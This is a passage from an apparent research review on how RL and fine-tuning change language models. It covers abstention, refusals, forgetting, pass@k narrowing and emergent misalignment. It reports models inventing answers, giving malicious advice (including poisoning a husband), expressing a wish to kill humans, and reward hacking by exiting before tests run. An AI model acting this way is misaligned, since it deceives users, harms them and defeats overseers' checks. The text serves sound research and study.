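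All four models got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop, from 67 problems to 44. The others dropped by 2, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, which could easily be chance. They had also followed few instructions to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

Longer reasoning seems to make models worse at following instructions. When Fu and colleagues gave a small reasoning model further reinforcement learning with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer, the share of problems on which it obeyed every instruction rose from 17.1 to 19.1 per cent, but its maths score fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it obeyed every instruction on 14.3 per cent of problems and scored 39.8 in maths. The team suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction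 at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B obeyed 59.3 per cent of the time instead of 43.8, though it solved fewer problems. It was therefore able to follow the instruction in at least some of the cases where it had failed.

Models do even worse when the instruction concerns the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that every open model it covers, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, complied in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Without a comparison from before training, these scores don't show a decline.

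### Unanswerable questions and invented answers

If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, a model should ask for the weight instead of giving a dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer definitively. Two reasoning models declined 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. People usually quote this figure, but both models had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on text from other models rather than by reinforcement learning.

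The same paper has some direct evidence on reinforcement learning from Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The model mostly got better at declining to answer during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context. It got worse after the last stage, which was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

In a more controlled experiment, reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, one model gave that reply to 8 per cent of unanswerable maths problems, and the other three to 1 per cent or less. In some cases the rate had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

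This happens because every ordinary training problem has an answer, so "I don't know" always earns a reward of 0, while a guess occasionally earns 1. Suppose one of eight attempts is a lucky guess, six are wrong and one says "I don't know". The lucky guess scores 2.65, and "I don't know" scores −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

A similar shift may lie behind the invented answers that OpenAI (2025) reported in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older o1 answered 47 per cent correctly and made up an answer 16 per cent of the time. For o3, the figures were 59 and 33 per cent. If both are shares of all questions, as the totals suggest, o1 left 37 per cent unanswered and o3 only 8 per cent. OpenAI likewise noted that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said that it did not yet know the cause. More willingness to guess can't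 be the whole story, since the share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25 to 36 per cent. (The smaller o4-mini invented answers 48 per cent of the time, which OpenAI put down partly to its knowing less.)

OpenAI had trained all three models with reinforcement learning on reasoning, so this compares two releases rather than models before and after that training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same pattern in DeepSeek's models. The reasoning model R1 declined to answer far fewer questions than its predecessor V3, but it was only modestly accurate on the extra questions it attempted.

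None of these measurements covers a model released in 2026, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from use. The rates therefore describe older models, but a reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" would create the same incentive to guess in a newer one.

### Refusing harmful requests

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-weight Qwen model before and after reasoning training, then trained it to refuse harmful requests. They tried two sets of 1,000 examples, one with short, fixed reasoning before each refusal and one with long reasoning.

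| Stage | Harmful questions given a harmful answer | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training the model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training weakened its reasoning. When trained on short refusals, it did worse than the original model, possibly because it had learned to stop thinking early.

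But every stage here was supervised fine-tuning, so these numbers don't show that reinforcement learning weakens refusals. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, passed 92 per cent of a difficult set of refusal tests, the same as o1. OpenAI had also taught both models to reason about its safety rules, which may be why their refusals didn't decline.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that reasoning models are generally less safe either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and ranks three reasoning models as the safest (two versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking). The paper, by researchers at Huawei, also warns that later training, and training on another model's outputs, can make a model less safe. A model can evidently reason and still refuse harmful requests, at least if its developers train it to do both.

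### Incomplete reward or interference

An ability can decline because the reward doesn't measure it. For example, if a user asks for a solution without commas, a correct solution earns a reward of 1 with or without them, so the reward does nothing to preserve instruction-following. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows mathematically that when several behaviours tie for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can change which one is best. A small bonus for following the instruction would therefore break the tie. Saying "I don't know" is more vulnerable, because a reward for correct answers alone actively discourages it.

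Interference can occur without such an incentive, because it comes from the shared weights. The two causes can also act together. Song and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but afterwards three of the four models also answered "I don't know" to fewer than 10 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The reward explains why the models stopped giving that answer in mathematics. The change must then have spread to factual questions through the shared weights.

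An experimenter can separate the causes by changing only the reward, as *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) does for several kinds of logical reasoning. When the reward depended only on the final answer, abductive reasoning (working back from evidence to an explanation) fell below the pretrained model's level in both training recipes tested. Giving the quality of the reasoning steps a 20 per cent weight in the reward restored it, with about the same amount of training. If interference from the training problems were the main cause, changing the reward should have helped much less.

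Song and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of their training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths: ordinary → mixed training | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
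| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

This is a strong result for a small change, but the mixture changed the problems as well as the reward, so the causes are harder to separate. The new problems could have worked as a kind of replay. A better test would include them in both runs and reward "I don't know" in only one. The smallest model hardly improved, perhaps because it said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. The remedy also lowered the three Qwen models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on a set of 40 harder competition problems.

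Other evidence suggests that the models can still detect when something is wrong with a question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but gave a definite answer anyway, and that a carefully written prompt made them decline to answer more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally recognise unsolvable problems but don't say so. These findings count against the idea that training erased the ability. Interference remains possible, because it can hide knowledge without destroying it, as it did with the old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

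The evidence that an incomplete reward is the cause is weaker for instruction following. Xu uses this explanation for Fu and colleagues' results, but Fu and colleagues' bonus undid most of the loss in Qwen2.5-7B even though it rewarded only the reasoning markers, not obedience to the user. The same bonus did nothing for the two maths models. Something other than a broken tie must be involved, perhaps the clearer separation between reasoning and answer. The loss of refusals in the safety-tax experiment looks more like ordinary interference, in which each new stage of training damages what the model learned before.

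If the reward is incomplete, the obvious remedy is to add what is missing, as much of the work in 2026 does. *SEIF* (2026) rewards a model for each instruction it obeys, which worked better than rewarding only answers that obeyed all of them. *ImpRIF* (2026) combines this kind of partial credit with a reward for good reasoning, and the combination beat either one alone on most outside tests. For safety, *SAVeR²* (2026) uses several checkable rewards at once to avoid a loss of general ability. If interference is the problem, protecting weights makes more sense. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training.

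Added rewards can also have loopholes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models rewarded for avoiding false claims learned to say less, so the researchers had to add countermeasures. But teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its performance on other tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

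Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal levels of new skill. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs. Because results depend heavily on settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between gaining new skills and keeping old ones. On six tests of existing abilities, including common sense, following instructions and coding, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly the same as they learned. The supervised models lost old abilities as they gained new ones, most sharply when learning mathematics. A robot-control model learning to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

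They then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting under either method. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent. It is still useful because a developer can measure it without examples of old tasks.

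Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model gives one right answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the old model is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$$

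A supervised data set that always uses the rarer right answer would push its probability to 1, for a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30. Both models would be right every time. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. (The proof and this example put the new model's probabilities first in the formula. Measured that way, the divergence predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93 per cent.)

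Learning from its own answers seems to protect the model from forgetting. When the researchers stopped penalising wrong attempts and only reinforced the right ones, the model still forgot little. Adding wrong examples to supervised training didn't reduce forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate the perfect solution closest to the original model, and supervised training on that caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A developer who has to use supervised fine-tuning could therefore choose answers close to what the model would write anyway. There is some hint that this works in the safety-tax experiment, where training on long refusals written by a DeepSeek model lowered a closely related DeepSeek model's science test score by only 1 point, compared with 7 or 8 points for two other models. However, the training also made the related model only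 slightly safer.

Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on a new task should harm performance on old ones, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

### Inside the model

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's attention heads, the separate units that carry out the attention step in each layer. To find the heads that the model relied on for chemistry questions, they replaced heads' activity with the same heads' activity on an altered question and looked for the smallest set whose replacement changed the answer. The original model relied on 297 of its 576 heads. The model still used 52 per cent of those 297 after supervised fine-tuning on science questions, and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but caused more forgetting.

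The percentages need to be compared with chance. The supervised model relied on about 265 heads, and a random choice of that many would include, on average, 46 per cent of the original ones. For the other model, chance would give 51 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore left barely more overlap than chance, which could mean that it reorganised nearly everything or that the search doesn't reliably find the same heads. Running the search several times on the unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations.

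The study also seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, because the model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less despite a larger KL divergence. But one small model and one task are too little evidence to overturn the KL rule. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on tests of old abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. The reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised model, so the study compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

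### Do gains in mathematics carry over?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, using the same maths problems. The supervised copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions.

| Test | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
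| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all of these scores, though instruction-following rose only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning improved mathematics nearly as much but greatly lowered other scores, though a score of 2.3 per cent seems to reflect unusable answers more than lost knowledge. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast across more than 20 published reasoning models, but those models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

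Differences in the tasks and models may explain the contrast between the IFEval result and Fu and colleagues' finding that models became worse at following instructions. IFEval's instructions come with everyday requests, while Fu and colleagues attached theirs to maths problems, where the reward had counted only the answer. Their models were also smaller and had been much worse at following instructions to begin with. None of the six tests in the table measures whether a model declines unanswerable questions, so a model could improve on all of them and still have stopped saying "I don't know".

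## Whether training on reasoning narrows what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a checker rewards a model's correct attempts, clearly improves scores in mathematics. But those scores usually measure how often a single attempt succeeds, so a model can score higher and still lose the ability to solve problems that it used to solve once in fifty tries. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve and less able to solve some harder ones.

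### Counting success over many attempts

The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem one time in ten.

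| Attempts per problem | Always solves half | Solves each one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 64 | 50% | 99.9% |

If training turned the second model into the first, its ordinary score would rise fivefold, but half the problems would have become unsolvable.

Testers don't know $p$, so they have the model make $n$ attempts and count the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

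$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct and $k$ is 4, then 15 of the 70 possible sets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@k is $1 - 15/70$, or 79 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 2 in 8 into the simpler formula gives 68 per cent, and on average that formula underestimates pass@k.

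### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, allowing 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models trained for coding and for maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

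They also followed a 7-billion-weight model through one long training run on competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

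After step 150, the score on new problems rose by only 3 points at one attempt and fell by more than 4 at 256.

These are net scores, but Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model also solved 23, and the trained version failed 4 of those but solved one new problem. In both cases, the trained version still solved 83 per cent of the problems the base model had solved.

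Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' solutions. The evidence for this stronger claim is thinner, since they directly checked the probability the base model gave those solutions on only two problems. The narrowing also wasn't universal. When they compared six training algorithms, models trained with three of them scored very slightly above the base model on new problems at 256 attempts, and all six did so on MATH-500, an easier set. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, raised the score at every number of attempts.

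### How problems interfere with one another

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain the narrowing by two effects. In the first, which they call negative interference, learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. As in fine-tuning, the direction of the change depends on the dot product of two gradients. Here they are the gradients of the log-probabilities of two correct solutions, each to a different problem. If the dot product is negative, rewarding one solution lowers the probability of the other.

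Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on about 40,000 maths problems and tracked how likely the models were to produce correct solutions that the base models had written. Those solutions became less likely as training went on. The size of the drop between saved copies of a model correlated strongly with the fall in its pass@128, the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts.

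The other effect, "winner-take-all", favours solutions that are already common. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.4, a different correct solution with probability 0.04, and a wrong answer otherwise. It produces the common solution ten times as often, so training reinforces it about ten times as strongly. At first both solutions become more likely and wrong answers less likely. Once wrong answers are scarce, the common solution starts to displace the rare one. The outlook is worse for a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred, because 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. In ordinary training the model learns nothing from those groups, while training on other problems keeps changing its weights.

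Losing one way of solving a problem does no harm while the more common way works, but the lost method may work better on other problems. Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in prose or by writing program code. Training shifted them towards prose because it worked better on the training problems, even though code had worked better on Minerva. The 7-billion-weight model's Minerva score rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent with 256 attempts.

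Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyses this mathematically by treating a model as a mixture of strategies shared by all problems. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this training.) Suppose prose solves 80 per cent of problems, code solves the other 20 per cent, and the model uses each half the time. It succeeds on 50 per cent of first attempts. If training makes it use prose 90 per cent of the time, that rises to 74 per cent. But the model now solves problems that need code on only 10 per cent of attempts instead of 50, and the share of all problems it solves within eight attempts falls from 99.6 to 91.4 per cent.

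Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any increase in the single-attempt success rate makes at least one problem harder to solve. The loss comes from sharing one policy across problems, since idealised training would never lower success on any problem if each had a separate policy. However, the base model need not overtake the trained model when both get more attempts, if the strategies that training favours also cover the hardest problems. The analysis assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether real models learn new ones.

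In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a small network that planned routes through a graph kept losing variety in its answers even after it solved every training problem. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a small KL penalty didn't help and left pass@128 much lower. They also made a trained model choose its words more randomly, to match the base model's variety, but this recovered only a little of the lost range. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect in models trained on board games. Training on several equally good moves per position preserved some of the variety.

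### Lucky answers

Critics object that a model given enough attempts may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model approved its reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When only answers were checked, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When reasoning was checked too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva.

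Approval by the judge that Wen and colleagues used to check reasoning is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged copies of 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. The judge approved 90 per cent of the intact solutions, 92 per cent of those with a wrong number inserted in the middle, and 71 per cent of those with a wrong final answer. It may still have caught cruder mistakes by the base model.

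Yue and colleagues checked by hand some solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. For difficult AIME problems, the count was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Base models also overtook the trained models in coding, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Lucky guesses inflate pass@k in competition mathematics, but they don't fully account for the narrowing.

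### Training that widens the range

A falling pass@k can hide newly solved problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem one time in 500 will fail all 256 attempts 60 per cent of the time.

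Between the fifth and twentieth rounds of training, average accuracy at one attempt on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The base model's pass@256 was 79.7 per cent, so stopping after five rounds would have avoided about half the loss and given up only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy at one attempt. When Chen and colleagues instead trained only on problems the model got wrong in all eight attempts, penalising the wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

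The choice of problems also mattered in *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on either about 4,000 easy problems or about 4,000 hard ones. Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large *k*, while training on the hard ones raised it, but slowly, because the model rarely earned a reward. Li and colleagues then added the first half of a written solution to each hard problem as a hint, and later shortened the hint to a quarter of the solution. Training went faster, and single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME, without hints, rose from 49.5 to 62.3 per cent. The hints came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so the smaller model wasn't learning only from its own attempts.

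Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where its most probable answer was wrong, and penalised it for losing the base model's answers. With the largest number of attempts allowed, their 7-billion-weight model beat the base model on all four tests, while a model trained the ordinary way did worse than the base model on three. With one attempt, the two methods gave about the same accuracy.

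*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. After longer training on varied tasks, its model could solve problems the base model couldn't, although Wen and colleagues note that the paper also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Longer training alone can't explain the gain, because it lowered pass@256 in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The variety of tasks and the details of the method probably mattered too.

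Making a model more reliable at skills it already has can also let it solve new problems, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is only 22 per cent. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem on 35 per cent of first attempts without having learned any new kind of step.

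### From small models to open conjectures

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, often far fewer, and mostly problems with known answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The narrowing seen in small models therefore hasn't kept frontier models from going well beyond problems with known answers. The proof doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Claude differs from the small models in many other ways and Alpöge guided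 the approach for much of the work. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the same model before and after its reasoning training.

The narrower claim that a change can raise the usual score while removing rarer successes still stands. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when a model's most common answer is correct and harms when the correct answer is present but less common. Repeated attempts are most useful on the second kind of problem, because a checker can pick out the correct answer. If training lowers a model's success rate on a hard problem from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, someone who asks once will hardly notice, but the chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts falls from 47 to 6 per cent.

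## When narrow training changes conduct broadly

A model can keep all its skills and still start to behave differently. It may help with a fraud it would once have refused, or give dangerous advice to a user who only said they were bored. Omohundro warned self-improving agents about this kind of change. An agent that became worse at arithmetic would still have a reason to repair the damage, but one whose goals had shifted might not.

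### Refusals lost to harmless training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that customers who fine-tuned these models could undo part of that training by accident. The researchers fine-tuned two models on several datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Then they gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The table shows the share of responses that got the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning.

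| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

The first two rows show what can happen when a customer means no harm, and the last two show deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse. As with other forgetting, a higher learning rate (combined with smaller batches of examples) generally did more damage.

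Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. Adding 250 lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1. The exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but refusals evidently need retesting after fine-tuning on harmless data, as they do after a long series of edits.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published version, reports that GPT-4o then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise "misaligned" answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the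 original model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model, when asked for its wish, wrote that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it, and that it advised a user who was tired of their husband to poison him. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

The 20 per cent figure somewhat overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

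The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the control experiments, which are the most informative part of the work. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when users had openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The two insecure data sets contain the same code, so one would expect them to interfere with the model's other abilities about equally. But in one set the writer gives users the insecure code they asked for, while in the other the writer adds flaws without telling them. The broad change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the writer.

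Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often. For example, it refused to give a recipe for napalm. But it gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often than the jailbroken model did. A test of refusals would therefore have detected the damage that Qi and colleagues found, but could easily have missed these malicious answers.

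### A feature for a type of character

Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then looked for what had changed inside the model, in four steps:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal state into a few active features from a list of 2.1 million.
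- They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 features that had become more active.
- They "steered" the model with each feature, which means adding the feature's direction to the internal state while the model writes, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.
- They looked up which texts activated those ten.

The strongest feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

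On this account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many types of character in its training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the feature for a malicious character, because doing so makes such code more probable. The same feature also makes the character's other typical remarks more probable, on any subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

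A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But this can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

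Emergent misalignment is broad because the model generalises from its new examples. This is the main way it differs from forgetting a skill, which only requires that old and new tasks share weights. The network in the addition experiment forgot that 1 + 3 = 4 although nothing in its new sums implied that the old ones were wrong. Springer and colleagues damaged models with random noise, which contains nothing to generalise from, and it would be very surprising if such noise made a model consistently recommend fraud. The models in Qi and colleagues' experiments may have lost refusals because they forgot to refuse, or because they learned from thousands of helpful answers that they should always comply.

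If training has strengthened a feature, a little more training should weaken it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, four examples at a time, and after 35 steps only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misconduct had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

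Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned models back and forth between good and bad data. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the apparent rapid recovery from it disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did in one. But when the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models, including the smallest, did worse on the same alignment test. Some of that is unsurprising, because the test includes questions about human safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code.

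They also saved copies of the models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they trained it at 3 per cent of the default learning rate instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of performance on the task.

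Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that developers can prevent emergent misalignment is probably too strong. "No significant misalignment" means only that their test didn't detect any, and the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no run that was much better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping early may therefore help partly because the model learns the bad examples less thoroughly.

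### When a model learns to cheat

Developers wouldn't normally train a chatbot to plant security flaws, but reinforcement learning can teach misconduct by accident if the checker that scores the model's work has a loophole. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before any tests run, so the checker finds no failures. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking.

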